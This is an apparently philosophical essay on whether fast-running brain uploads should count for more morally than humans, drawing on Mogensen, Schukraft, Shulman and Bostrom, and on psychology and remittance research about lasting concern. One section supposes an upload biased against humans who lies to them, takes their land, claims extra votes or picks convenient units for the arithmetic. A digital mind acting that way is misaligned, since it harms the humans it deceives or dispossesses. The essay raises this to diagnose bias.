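Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether an upload's four-year prison sentence should be measured in calendar time or subjective time. At S = 1,000, four calendar years would feel like 4,000 years to the upload, which is far too harsh a penalty for burglary, while four subjective years would pass in 35 hours. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the subjective measure partly by appealing to people's strong intuitions in its favour in cases like this. It also complains that writers who mention the two kinds of time mostly just note the difference. For example, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) treats subjective time as the correct measure of the well-being gained from a longer life, and cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had offered no argument for it.

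Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), describes and rejects a common argument for the principle, which uses replays of a single life. Suppose tiny probes record everything that happens in a woman's nervous system from birth to death, and engineers later run the recording as a simulation twice, once in less than an hour and once over decades. If simulations can be conscious, both runs produce a person who has exactly the woman's experiences, and neither person could tell which run she was in. Many people conclude that the two lives contain equal amounts of joy and suffering. If so, clock time must be the wrong measure, because it would assign the slow run hundreds of thousands of times more of both.

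Measuring suffering by clock time also implies, oddly, that a doctor could make an upload's headache a thousand times less bad by speeding her up from S = 1 to S = 1,000, even though she would still feel every moment of it. *The Value of Time* (2015), a philosophy blog post, raises a similar difficulty about speeding up a whole life.

Jason Schukraft argued for the subjective measure in a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares ways of helping animals and people. How bad an electric shock is for an animal depends on how much it hurts, whatever the current. Schukraft saw no reason to treat duration differently, so he multiplied felt intensity by felt duration to measure how good or bad an experience is. He thought there was about a 70% chance that species differ in their rate of experience by enough to matter morally. He estimated that songbirds and honeybees have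 2 to 10 times as many moments of experience per second as humans, and that the rate varies by a factor of 100 at most across the whole animal kingdom.

At S = 1,000 an upload would lie far outside that range, but the evidence that she lives faster would be better than for any bird. Schukraft had to rely on signs such as reaction times, and an animal may react quickly without being conscious of it. Anyone with access to an upload's computer could read off her speed. If uploads are conscious at all, the remaining question is whether living faster makes an hour of pain worse.

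### Mogensen's doubts about felt duration

Mogensen thinks it probably doesn't. He answers Schukraft's comparison with intensity in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of his paper for general readers. When someone touches a hot stove, how much the burn hurts matters more than how hot the metal is, and how long it hurts matters more than how long the hand stays on the stove. But a clock can measure how long the burn hurts, so the comparison gives no reason to think subjective time matters.

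Mogensen's main argument is that nobody has explained what felt duration is in a way that makes it matter. One theory is that time seems to slow down when thoughts speed up relative to outside events. It draws on reports from accidents, such as that of a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour and who said afterwards that the few seconds before the car stopped had seemed like five minutes. Mogensen accepts that this theory may explain the feeling, but he sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the sufferer is thinking faster relative to outside events.

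Uploads make his point more vivid. An upload watching live video of a human street would see events lag far behind her thoughts, while events among her fast friends in a virtual city would keep pace with them. If the theory were right about how bad pain is, her toothache would get worse whenever she looked at the street. A defender of the principle can reply that Bostrom and Yudkowsky meant something else. They deliberately set aside racing thoughts, such as those that cocaine produces, because the brain's basic processes probably don't speed up then, whereas in an upload everything runs faster. But that reply doesn't explain why a faster brain should make an hour of pain worse, so Mogensen's question remains open.

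The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it takes up more frames. Some evidence for frames is that people watching a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. If pain came in frames, we could count them to measure how long it felt. But consciousness could be continuous in some minds, and a continuous mind might have only one frame between waking and sleeping. The theory would then absurdly imply that eight hours of pain is no worse for that mind than one second.

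Mogensen considers a way to rescue the theory. Perhaps pain comes in short bursts with unnoticed gaps between them, and a faster frame rate packs the bursts more closely together. More of each hour would then contain pain. There is a limit to this, however:

greatest possible increase = 1 + (length of gap ÷ length of burst)

If bursts of pain lasted 10 milliseconds and the gaps between them lasted 40, closing every gap would make an hour of pain five times worse. It could become 1,000 times worse only if the bursts filled no more than a thousandth of an ordinary human's painful hour. Even then, the pain would be worse only because it took up more clock time. An upload's pain might not increase, since a faster computer would presumably shorten both the bursts and the gaps, and pain would fill the same share of each hour.

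Mogensen also argues that one experience can be worse than another even if nobody could tell them apart from the inside. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a perfectly steady pain, in one case for one second and in another for two. Every instant of the shorter pain has an exact match in the longer one, but the longer pain is surely worse.

If the mind in this example runs at the same speed both times, the longer pain also lasts twice as long in subjective time, so the principle gives the right answer. A defender could also argue that the two runs of the woman's life are equal because the computer takes the same steps in both, rather than because she can't tell them apart from the inside. Mogensen replies that a list of steps leaves out how long they take, and real experience takes time. One reader of his summary pointed out that slowing a computer's clock usually lengthens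 only the pauses between steps. On this view, the pauses matter no more than dreamless sleep does. This seems a good answer for computers that work this way, if the pauses contain no experience.

Mogensen admits he has no proof and invites others to find a better theory. He suggests 10 to 30%, compared with Schukraft's 70%, and therefore thinks we should give much less weight to fast digital minds.

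Turning such doubts into a weight is surprisingly hard. Suppose an upload thinks there is a 10% chance that subjective time is the right measure and a 90% chance that clock time is. If she uses a human's hour of pain as her unit, an upload's calendar hour of pain is worth either 1,000 units or one, which averages to about 101. If she uses an upload's calendar hour as her unit, a human's hour is worth either a thousandth of a unit or one, which averages to about 0.9, so an upload's hour is worth only about 1.1 human hours. Her beliefs are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from her choice of unit.

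Mogensen's arguments apply most directly to pain and pleasure, so they weaken the first worked case more than the second. In 40 calendar years, an upload could write far more books and make far more friends than any human. Someone who values achievement and friendship for their own sake can count those books and friendships without deciding how to measure time. But some interests hardly depend on duration. A man who wants to keep his house, or wants people to tell him the truth, doesn't want it any less because he thinks a thousand times more slowly than an upload. The principle covers only cases where duration matters, so it gives an upload no reason to count these wishes for less.

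### Whether hours add up across people

Someone can accept the principle and still refuse to add one person's hours to another's. Refusing doesn't always help humans. In the first case, the upload faces six weeks of pain and each human faces an hour. If a rescuer compares the upload with each human separately, the upload has the strongest claim, even if there were a million humans.

Humans do better if everyone has an equal claim to help, however much experience is at stake. Lifeboat crews don't choose whom to rescue by how many years each swimmer has left. A rescuer who followed this rule might toss a coin between one human and one upload, and would save two humans over one upload even if the upload had 40,000 years left. The rule is more plausible for saving lives than for relieving pain. Few people think a minute of toothache gives someone as strong a claim on a dentist as a week of it.

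*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) likewise focuses on the number of individuals, but to forecast how many digital minds there will be, not to settle what anyone owes them. By this count, an upload at S = 1,000 is one mind. But if Hanson is right that cost is proportional to speed, running her costs about as much as running a thousand copies of her at S = 1. Together the copies would live as many subjective years as she would, but they would have a thousand claims and she would have one. Giving each mind an equal claim would therefore stop uploads from outweighing humans by running faster, but uploads could still outweigh humans if there were more of them.

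### Whole lives and later years

Some people think that fairness depends on whole lives, and that those who have had the least should come first. An upload scanned at 30 who has run at S = 1,000 for one calendar month has had about 113 years of life. On this view, a 40-year-old human would have the stronger claim to rescue, even though the upload could gain far more.

This protects humans only if we count the upload's past in subjective time. By the clock she is still 30, ten years younger than the human. But if she uses subjective time to claim a long future, she must also accept that she has had a long past. The principle would then favour the human, if fairness matters more than the size of the benefit.

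Fairness would not favor slow humans over every upload. Shulman and Bostrom think many digital minds might live only briefly before their owners replaced them with newer ones. They suggest these minds could have an especially strong claim to more life, because it may be unfair to die young when others live long. A copy made this morning might remember 30 years of her original's life, and it is unclear whether those years should count as hers.

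Another reply is that further years may be worth less and less. Suppose each extra year of life is worth 1% less than the year before it. The total value of n extra years is then:

value = (1 − 0.99^n) ÷ 0.01

This comes to about 33 for the human's 40 years and 100 for the upload's 40,000. Saving the upload would be worth only about three times as much as saving the human, so four humans would outweigh her. If the value of each year fell by 0.1% instead, it would take 26 humans. This differs from impatience with slow results because the later years lose value through repetition, not delay.

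The case for a decline of this kind rests mostly on boredom, or on the idea that people eventually do what they most wanted to do. Shulman and Bostrom argue that designers could free digital minds from boredom, and an upload might edit out her own. A fixed rate of decline applied from birth also implies, absurdly, that an upload aged 10,000 would have almost nothing left to gain from living, however much she enjoyed it. The argument is weaker still for pain, since the thousandth hour of agony is not obviously less bad than the first.

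### Who gets more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom call a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources a "super-beneficiary". They call a being whose interests count for more because it has higher moral status a "super-patient". An upload who benefits from speed would be a super-beneficiary, but she would not necessarily have higher moral status than a human.

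An uploaded mind can use money to buy more life, since faster hardware gives it more subjective years in each calendar year. A rich biological human can buy better doctors but not an extra thousand years. The extra years go to someone who already exists, so they matter even to people who think we have no duty to create happy people.

But running an upload faster doesn't reduce the resources she needs for each year she experiences, because the resources she uses rise in proportion to her speed. She needs less than a human because she doesn't need food, houses or hospitals. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds alive for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Multiplying that figure by an upload's speed would count the same benefit twice.

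*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* combines speed with several other advantages, including the ease of making copies. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses a single being who outweighs a human with a crowd that outweighs one only collectively. Speed can make a single being outweigh a human, since one person gets all the extra years. It is therefore harder to dismiss for anyone who accepts large benefits to individuals but dislikes adding up small ones across many people.

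Shulman and Bostrom point out that a simple utilitarian would give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. They prefer a compromise in which humans keep 0.01% of resources. If digital minds made the economy 10,000 times larger, that share would equal everything the world produces today. The economy would reach that size in a little over a calendar year under Hanson's forecast of monthly doubling. So an upload could accept that digital minds gain more welfare from the same resources and still provide generously for humans, since digital minds would keep the other 99.99%.

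### Telling arithmetic from bias

An upload who adds up hours of pain makes three judgements, whether or not she writes them down:

weight of relief = calendar hours × S × weight per subjective hour

If she accepts the principle, she uses the true value of S for everyone and gives everyone's subjective hours the same weight. Mogensen may be right that this is a mistake, but it is not a bias against humans. She would be biased if, in the last term, she gave a human's subjective hour less weight than an upload's, and only that would confirm the argument's conclusion.

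An outsider would struggle to tell whether she is biased against humans or just adding up hours. If she relieves one upload instead of 999 humans, her choice fits the principle. If she does the same when there are 1,500 humans, and claims to be adding up hours, she must be giving each human hour less than two thirds of the weight of an upload hour. But she could claim that the upload was running faster or was in more intense pain, and few humans could check.

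A fairer test would make the subjective hours equal. Suppose a biological human and an upload running at S = 1 each face an hour of the same pain. If she always helps the upload, she is favouring her own kind, since both run at the same speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's separate principle for this case is that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever their brains are made of. They were thinking of artificial minds, but the principle protects biological humans equally well. If she instead neglects both of them to help a fast upload who also faces one subjective hour of pain, she is biased against slowness.

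She could also misuse the principle without noticing, most easily by moving from "he lives fewer hours in a year" to "he matters less". Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that someone might save a human before a bird because the human has more to lose, without ranking humans above birds. Schukraft was less sure that a faster rate of experience affects moral status than that it affects welfare. Once an upload believed that humans mattered less, she might feel free to lie to them, take their land or claim extra votes for herself, although whether she may do these things doesn't depend on counting hours of pain.

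Or she might apply the arithmetic only where it suited her. She could count her long future and ignore her long past, or choose the unit that turns a 10% chance into a weight of 101. She could cite the suffering of fast minds as a reason not to help humans, then spend the money on a nicer virtual house. Shulman and Bostrom warn humans who want to put their own kind first that people have long used arguments for doing so to justify oppression. The warning would also apply to uploads if they held power.

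Her attitude to uploads faster than herself would help show whether she believes in the principle. At Hanson's standard speeds, an upload at S = 1,000 might work for a manager at S = 8,000. If both were in pain and help could reach only one of them for the next calendar hour, the principle would favour the manager by eight to one. If she accepts that result, she probably does believe in the principle. But she can't easily justify using the same reasoning against her brother if she finds it outrageous when it favours her boss over her.

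## Shared origins and the memory of having a body

Four separate arguments support the hope that uploads would go on caring about biological humans: uploads would have human relatives and friends, think of their own past as human, know from experience what it is like to have a body, and keep the moral convictions they had before the scan. Any of these arguments could fail without the others failing, and they don't all protect the same people. An upload might be generous to her brother because she loves him, but she would need some other reason to be generous to a human stranger.

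### What each argument needs

Kinship reliably motivates people to help, but it covers few people. In 2007 the psychologist Elainie Madsen and colleagues asked people in Britain and South Africa to hold a painful sitting position, and paid one of their relatives according to how long the participant held it. On the whole, people put up with more pain for closer relatives. An upload has no genes to pass on, but people treat someone as a sister because they grew up with her, and the upload would remember that.

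If Hanson is right that most uploads would be copies of a few hundred people, kinship would protect hardly anyone. Three hundred originals with 150 relatives and friends each would cover 45,000 people, about one human in 180,000. A man whose sister was copied a million times would have a million sisters who remembered teaching him to ride a bicycle, but each might leave it to the others to keep in touch with him. Cheap uploading would extend this protection to far more people, because nearly every human would then have relatives among the uploads.

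People with traumatic childhoods may be less inclined to help close relatives and more inclined to help strangers, according to research described in Science in Poland's *Childhood experiences change way we help family and strangers, study finds*. A faithful copy of such a person would presumably have the same inclinations.

The argument from identity starts from how an upload would talk about herself. If she says "I broke my arm when I was six", she means a biological child's arm. Philosophers dispute whether she would be right to call that child herself, but only her own view affects what she cares about. It is harder to show that identifying with that child would make her care about people who are still biological, since a man can be proud of growing up in a fishing village and still vote to close its harbour.

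An upload who remembers being hungry or tired could understand those feelings in strangers too, since they are much the same for everyone. The Reducing Suffering essay *How important is experiencing suffering for caring about suffering* suggests that suffering moves people more strongly, and less abstractly, if they have suffered in a similar way themselves. This argument works only if the upload's memory brings back how bad the experience was. It also applies only to experiences she has had, so someone who uploads at 30 may know what flu is like but not what it is like to grow old.

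Moral convictions protect strangers most directly, because someone who believes that all people matter equally doesn't need a personal tie to them to care about them. But the belief only helps strangers if she acts on it, and many people who hold it today do little for strangers abroad. An upload who kept the same belief unchanged would help human strangers about as much as these people do now.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists inherited human motives among the supposed advantages of developing uploads before other kinds of powerful AI, though he isn't confident that these motives would make uploads safe. The essay against brain-emulation research on the Effective Altruism Forum includes the same argument and the same reservation. Neither work tests whether people who have left a condition behind still care about those in it, but psychologists have, with mixed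 results.

### Judging people who fail to cope

Earlier research mostly favoured the argument from knowledge. In one experiment, people who had acne when they were younger felt more compassion for a teenager with acne than people who had always had clear skin did. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, suspected that this compassion might not extend to people who fail to cope.

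The first study took place at a "polar plunge" near Chicago, where people jump into icy water in March. Researchers randomly assigned 54 participants to answer questions either before their plunge or within a week after it. Each read about Pat, who waits in the cold in his swimming trunks, loses his nerve and goes home. Those who had already plunged felt less compassion for Pat (d = 0.65) and more contempt (d = 0.79).

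Ruttan and colleagues also tested whether people who had done the plunge were harsh simply because they had learned that it was easier than it looked. They asked students about an employee who had given up halfway through a tiring 20-minute test of memorising nine-digit numbers. Some students answered while taking the same test, some a week after taking it and some without taking it. Those in the middle of the test were the kindest, although they should have been harsh too if experience had taught them that it was easy.

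The table shows the average ratings from these experiments and two online ones. Compassion runs from 1 to 7 and competence from 0 to 100. In the last three rows, the columns refer to the raters' own history of being bullied.

| Person judged | Rating | Had come through it | Going through it now | Never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backed out of the plunge | Compassion | 3.54 | – | 4.60 |
| Gave up on the memory test | Competence | 41.9 | 54.3 | 47.4 |
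| Unemployed, began selling drugs | Compassion | 4.36 | 5.15 | 4.78 |
| Bullied, injured other students | Compassion | 4.89 | – | 5.43 |
| Bullied, put up with it | Compassion | 5.98 | – | 5.68 |
| Lost a sibling, injured other students | Compassion | 4.15 | – | 4.05 |

People who had been bullied judged a bullied boy who turned violent more harshly than others did. They were slightly kinder to one who put up with the bullying, but that difference could easily be chance. Having been bullied made no clear difference to how they judged a grieving boy who did the same violent things, so their harshness seems to apply only to people who fail to cope with something they got through themselves.

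Some of these gaps are less striking than they look. In the memory test and unemployment studies, the researchers compared people who had already been through the hardship with the other two groups combined, so part of the difference arose because people who were still suffering were unusually kind. Even the harshest raters in the unemployment study gave a drug dealer a compassion score above the scale's midpoint.

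Ruttan and colleagues give two reasons for the harshness. People remember that a divorce was dreadful but can't feel the dread again, so they judge the divorce by how they feel now, which is mostly fine. They also know that they got through it. Together, these make the ordeal seem easier than it was, and people who buckle under it seem weak. In the unemployment study, those who had found work again thought unemployment was easier to overcome than the other groups did, and this partly explained their lack of compassion.

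When the researchers asked 112 people which of two teachers would go easier on the violent boy, 99 wrongly chose the teacher who had been bullied as a teenager. Anyone who feels sure that an uploaded mind would be kind to humans because it was once human may be making the same mistake.

### Whether an upload would react the same way

Half of this explanation fits an upload badly. She became fast because a technician scanned her brain and ran it on a faster computer, not through her own effort. She doesn't remember slowness as a hardship either, because nobody living at S = 1 feels slow. She remembers chatting with her brother at an ordinary pace. So she has no grounds for thinking "I coped with being slow, so why can't he?", and her brother isn't failing to cope with anything by living an ordinary human life.

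The other half fits an upload rather well. Biological humans get hungry every day, but an upload whose virtual body never needs food might remember that hunger was unpleasant without feeling any of its urgency. Ruttan and colleagues suggest that people could guard against this kind of forgetting by writing down their views during an ordeal, or by considering how many others fail at it. Uploads could also give themselves a hungry or aching body for a day, though they would have to want to, and a day of hunger they can switch off is not much like poverty.

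Any harshness would probably fall on humans struggling with things the upload had managed in her biological life. If she gave up drinking at 35, she might have little patience with a human who relapses at 40. She could still be kind to humans who cope, but those who fail to cope are often the ones who most need help.

Growing up is a closer parallel to uploading than an icy plunge. Every adult was once a child, and no adult grew up by willpower. Adults generally don't despise children for being small, but they forget how long an afternoon can feel or how much a lost toy can hurt, and they make decisions about children's lives without asking them. If uploads treated biological humans similarly, humans might find them fond but bossy, and forgetful of what biological life is like. Uploads might be less kind than this parallel suggests, because adults have strong protective feelings towards children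 that uploads may not have towards slower adults.

Some uploads might also believe they had earned their place. If firms copied only the few hundred most productive people, those people would have won a fierce competition, and they might think anyone with enough talent and discipline could have done the same. That belief would supply the missing half of the explanation, though it would come from being chosen rather than from overcoming slowness.

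### Self-made and inherited wealth

In *If I Could Do It, So Can They* (2022), Koo, Piff and Shariff looked for this attitude among the rich. They first asked 289 Americans to compare people who became rich with people born rich. Most expected those who became rich to feel more empathy for the poor and to see how hard it is to escape poverty.

Koo and colleagues then surveyed 479 Americans who called themselves upper-middle or upper class and had household incomes above $80,000. They counted those who had grown up in a lower class as having become rich. People who had become rich agreed less that it is difficult to improve one's position in the United States, scoring 2.85 on a five-point scale against 3.30 for people born rich (d = 0.39). A second survey, of 553 people in the top fifth of incomes, found a smaller gap, 2.86 against 3.13 (d = 0.22). In both surveys, people who thought it was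 easier to rise tended to have less empathy for the poor.

But this pattern doesn't establish that people who became rich have less empathy overall. Humble origins could make them think rising is easy, which lowers empathy, and also leave them with poor cousins, which raises it. The surveys also classed someone who had moved from the middle class to the upper-middle class as having become rich, and such a person may remember little hardship. Some may even have invented the hardship they recall. According to Stanford's *Why People Who Have It Easy Claim They Had It Rough*, privileged people overstate their past hardships to avoid admitting they had advantages.

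Koo and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 492 people imagined being a senior vice president at a family-owned company. Half imagined working their way up from an ordinary job, and half imagined that their own family owned the company and had hired them straight into the post. Both groups then read about Pat, an employee who had stayed at the bottom for 15 years. Those who had imagined rising thought promotion was much less difficult (3.17 on a seven-point scale, against 4.89 for the other group), and this belief was associated with less empathy for Pat. The groups had some reason to differ, since it is hard for anyone else to get ahead in a company that gives its best jobs to the owner's children. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that the company may have seemed fairer in one version than in the other.

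A similar attitude appears outside the United States. *Causal attributions of poverty* cites an analysis of Russian and Estonian data in which a rise in family income made people more likely to blame poverty on the failings of the poor. But *The influence of class mobility on pain empathy among the wealthy* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) found a less tidy result in China. Over four weeks, 39 students played the parts of four rich men, two self-made and two born rich, while looking at photographs of hands and feet that supposedly belonged to a struggling worker called Wang Ming. Some photographs showed painful injuries and others were harmless.

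When students played a self-made man, their brain response 200 to 300 milliseconds after a photograph appeared was smaller for painful photographs than for harmless ones. When they played a man born rich, it was about the same for both. A later response was stronger for painful photographs in every role. The early result could mean more empathy or less, and the later one gives no sign that imagining success reduced empathy. Results from students pretending to be chief executives are also weak evidence about people who have spent decades getting rich.

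Wealth alone doesn't seem to make people selfish. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reports that people of higher social class are slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative. Being better off than humans probably wouldn't make uploads less generous. Believing that humans could easily have done as well would be more likely to do so.

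### Compassion after suffering

Other psychologists have found that people who have suffered become more compassionate. Vollhardt named this idea in *Altruism born of suffering and prosocial behavior following adverse life events* and argued that suffering can lead people to help outsiders as well as members of their own group.

Lim and DeSteno (2016), in *Suffering and Compassion*, asked 224 Americans online about misfortunes such as illness, violence, bereavement and disasters. Those who had suffered more severely described themselves as more compassionate (a standardised coefficient of 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match), but how often or how recently they had suffered did not predict their compassion. Participants could then give up to a dollar of their $1.50 payment to the Red Cross. Those well above average in compassion gave about 25 cents more than those well below it.

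Lim and DeSteno then tested 51 students in a laboratory. Each watched a computer assign 45 minutes of tedious puzzles to an actor posing as another student. The actor told the experimenter that he had been feeling ill and had a doctor's appointment, but stayed when the experimenter couldn't promise him another date. Participants could leave by a side exit or stay and do some of his puzzles, and 16 of them stayed. Again, those who had suffered more severely were more compassionate in general, and those who felt more compassion at the time spent longer helping.

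These are correlations, and people with hard lives may differ from others in many ways besides their suffering. Participants also rated their own compassion, and people who see themselves as survivors may also like to see themselves as kind. But people gave up time or money to help the actor and the Red Cross, and most of the evidence on uploads includes no such behavior.

The results conflict less with those of Ruttan and colleagues than they first appear to. The ill student had not failed at anything, and neither had the people the Red Cross helps. Most of the misfortunes on Lim and DeSteno's list, such as bereavement, were not challenges that a person could win, and people who live through an earthquake usually know that luck had a lot to do with it. An upload leaving her body is more like someone leaving a disaster zone than someone overcoming a challenge, so her memories might well make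 her kinder. However, this research concerns severe suffering, and many uploads would remember comfortable lives in their bodies.

*Investigating the role of adversity and benevolence beliefs* (2025) measured how benevolent 1,157 people thought the world was, then recorded their misfortunes in later years. More misfortunes were associated with more volunteering and charity work, but only among people who saw the world as benevolent. Her own past troubles might therefore not make an upload much more compassionate if she thought humans were selfish or ungrateful.

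Guilt may matter too. Lim and DeSteno later asked 127 American adults to record their emotions every day for three weeks. According to The Psychologist, guilt and compassion tended to rise and fall together, and the researchers concluded that guilt about past hardship drives much of the link between suffering and compassion. An upload might feel guilty about a family who could not afford to follow her, but she could also stop feeling guilty by not thinking about them.

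They have also found that people with hard pasts are less prone to "compassion fade", the tendency to feel less as the number of victims grows. According to Northeastern University's *Here's the secret to unlocking our compassion*, this is because they believe they can help. That resistance would be useful in an upload who knew most of the eight billion humans only as a number. But it depends on her believing that her help will work, and a long wait for results could weaken that belief.

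### Which group an upload would call her own

None of these studies shows whether uploads and biological humans would think of themselves as one group. In the 1990s, the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed that people treat outsiders better once they see them as fellow members of a larger group. They called this a common ingroup identity. If they are right, whether favouritism towards one's own group helped or hurt a human stranger would depend on whether the upload thought of herself as human.

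An experiment with football fans suggests how easily people change whom they count as one of their own. In 2005 the psychologist Mark Levine and colleagues recruited students who supported Manchester United and asked them about their club. On the way to another building, each student saw a runner slip and clutch his ankle in pain. Nearly all of them helped if he wore a United shirt, but only about a third did if he wore a plain shirt or one from Liverpool, United's rivals. The researchers then repeated the experiment with other United supporters, but asked them about being football fans instead. Most helped the runner when he wore either club's shirt, and few helped when he wore the plain one.

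The samples were small, but the students believed they were helping a real person, and a few questions were enough to change whom they helped. So whether an upload sees her group as "human" or "upload" may not be fixed. She could see herself as a human on the anniversary of her father's death and as an upload at a meeting about electricity prices. Her memory of having a body would let her identify as human, which an AI with no human past could not do, but something would have to bring that identity to mind.

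Whom an upload meant by "we" would depend largely on her daily life. If she worked only with other fast minds, she would usually mean them. A human colleague, or a church or pension fund with members of both kinds, would give her reasons to use the word more widely. If the law let her keep her nationality and her vote, these could also remind her that she belonged to the same public as a brother who had not uploaded.

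How biological humans treated uploads would affect whether uploads still identified with them. In 1999 the psychologist Nyla Branscombe and colleagues found that Black Americans who saw more prejudice against them identified more strongly with their own group. If courts ruled that uploads were only software, or if families mourned their uploaded relatives as dead, uploads would have good reason to stop calling themselves human.

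Uploads might be proud to call themselves human and still look down on biological humans. The psychologists Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel argued in 1999 that when two groups belong to a larger one, each tends to treat itself as the model for the whole and to judge the other a poor example of it. Uploads might think they were better at being human because they were wiser, better read and harder to kill, and see biological humans as unfinished versions of themselves.

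Uploads might also be too large a group to feel much loyalty to one another. Hanson expects the copies of one person, which he calls a clan, to trust one another more than they trust outsiders. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman goes further and imagines groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An upload devoted to her clan would treat both biological humans and unrelated uploads as outsiders. Her loyalty would still put humans at a disadvantage, though not because they were slow or biological. Her clan would also share whatever love the original person had for her brother.

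Asking an upload which group she belonged to would reveal little, because the question could prompt the answer, as it did with the football fans. It would be better to watch whom she helped when nobody had raised the subject, then see whether her choices changed after she had looked through photographs of her childhood. If they did, her memory of having a body would be affecting whom she helped, and people who wanted uploads to care about humans would know what to remind them of. Otherwise, her concern for humans would have to come from her ties and principles.

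## Whether concern would last through subjective centuries

Ties and principles can both weaken over the many subjective years an upload would live. If she runs at S = 1,000 without pause, then one calendar year after leaving her body she will have lived 1,000 subjective years. Her biological friends will be a year older and may still have the same jobs.

Suppose we could measure her concern for her brother, such as by how much she would give up to spare him a week of pain. If that number halved every 50 subjective years, it would halve every 18 calendar days and fall to about a millionth of its starting value after a calendar year. If it instead fell in inverse proportion to the square root of elapsed time, starting from 100% at the end of the first subjective year, about 3% would remain after a calendar year. The table compares the two rules.

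| Subjective time since the scan | Calendar time | Halving every 50 subjective years | Falling with the square root of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 days | 87% | 32% |
| 25 years | 9 days | 71% | 20% |
| 100 years | 5 weeks | 25% | 10% |
| 300 years | 16 weeks | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 years | 1 year | 0.0001% | 3.2% |

Both rules are only illustrations, because nobody has measured such a rate. They show that the shape of the decline matters as much as its speed. The square-root rule leaves far more concern than the other after a thousand years, but less for most of the first two centuries, because its early losses are steeper.

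Concern might also fall for a while and then level off, for example by dropping to 40% of its original level in five years and staying there for the next 995. Some kinds of memory behave roughly like this.

### What people remember after decades

For *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested 733 people who had learned Spanish at school, some 50 years earlier. Most had hardly used it since. Their knowledge shrank quickly for three to six years, then stayed level for up to 30 years before shrinking again. Much of it remained after 50 years, especially among those who had studied Spanish for longer or earned better grades. Bahrick estimated that each piece of knowledge lasted either less than six years or more than 25. He called the lasting part "permastore", after permafrost.

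The late decline may be due more to old age than to elapsed time, as the reference work Loterre notes. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope make the same point about *Fifty years of memory for names and faces* (Bahrick, Bahrick and Wittlinger, 1975), an earlier experiment that tested 392 people on the names and yearbook portraits of their high-school classmates. Memory dropped sharply about 47 years after graduation, when the participants were in their late sixties. An upload whose simulated brain cells did not age might avoid that drop. But the longest gap in the experiment was 57 years, which an upload at S = 1,000 would live through in three weeks. Nobody knows whether a human brain could hold ten lifetimes of new memories as well as the old ones.

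Emigrants resemble uploads more closely than former language students do. *Fifty Years of Language Maintenance and Language Dominance in Bilingual Hispanic Immigrants* (Bahrick, Hall and colleagues, 1994) tested 801 Cuban and Mexican immigrants and found no loss of Spanish over 50 years in the United States. Most still spoke about as much Spanish as English, so they had plenty of practice. Spanish remained their stronger language on tests of vocabulary and listening, but English became stronger for naming examples of a category about 12 years after they arrived. An upload might likewise remember her human friends well, yet think of other uploads first when deciding whom to invite or help.

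These experiments measured knowledge, which can last longer than concern. A man may remember his first wife's telephone number for 50 years, long after he has stopped caring about her. Affection can also outlast knowledge, as when a woman with dementia forgets her daughter's name but is still delighted to see her. So the research gives some reason to think an upload would go on knowing what human life is like, which the argument from memory of embodiment needs, but it doesn't show whether the upload would still be moved by that knowledge.

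### Money sent home

Remittances, the money emigrants send to their relatives, are better evidence about concern because they cost the sender something. Economists have long debated the remittance decay hypothesis, which holds that emigrants send less the longer they stay away.

Some studies support the remittance decay hypothesis, that migrants eventually send less money home the longer they are away. Makina and Masenge (2015), in *The time pattern of remittances and the decay hypothesis*, found that migrants in South Africa sent more at first, then less after about eight years. Gounder (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Time Pattern of Remittances and Tongan Migrants*, found that payments from 309 Tongan households in New Zealand peaked at about 17 years. Other studies have found no decline. Brown (1998), in *Do Migrants' Remittances Decline over Time?*, surveyed Tongans and Western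 Samoans in Sydney and rejected the hypothesis. The World Bank's *Long absence does not necessarily kill love* found that payments by Bangladeshi emigrants kept rising with time abroad, but at a slowing rate.

The effect of time away on remittances can differ even among emigrants from one country. Piotrowski and Strzelecki (2024), in *Remittance Decay among Polish Emigrants in the UK, Germany, Netherlands and Ireland*, found that remittances declined with time away in Germany and the UK but not in the Netherlands, with mixed results in Ireland. A problem in much of this research is that people who have been away for 20 years left in a different period from people who have been away for two, and may have been less generous or less poor from the start. Piotrowski and Strzelecki separated the effects of time away from those of the year of departure, and found that time away sometimes mattered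 on its own.

Payments can also fall for reasons other than fading concern. Meyer (2020) explains in *Home Is Where I Spend My Money* that migrants often send less once their wives and children have joined them or their parents have died. They may send more again when their own children are independent and their parents need help. Meyer also cites research finding that immigrants in the Netherlands did not cut their payments as long as they knew people back home and planned to return.

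An emigrant's parents often die within a few decades of her leaving, but an upload's parents would live far longer in her subjective time. If her mother had 25 years left to live, the upload would experience them as 25,000 years, far longer than any career Hanson expects. Her brother could join her only by uploading, and if he didn't, he would still be there to need her help. Both facts make her ties more likely to last than an emigrant's, if nothing else weakens them.

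But some payments reveal less concern than they appear to. The World Bank reports that better-off households in Bangladesh received more money from relatives abroad, the opposite of what we would expect if the senders were mainly responding to need. *Remembrances of things past*, which followed 242 households in the Indian state of Kerala for 20 years, found that each additional male heir made payments 8% to 31% more likely. It suggests that heirs send money to compete for the inheritance. An emigrant who hopes to inherit the family land may therefore keep sending money long after he has stopped caring about his brothers.

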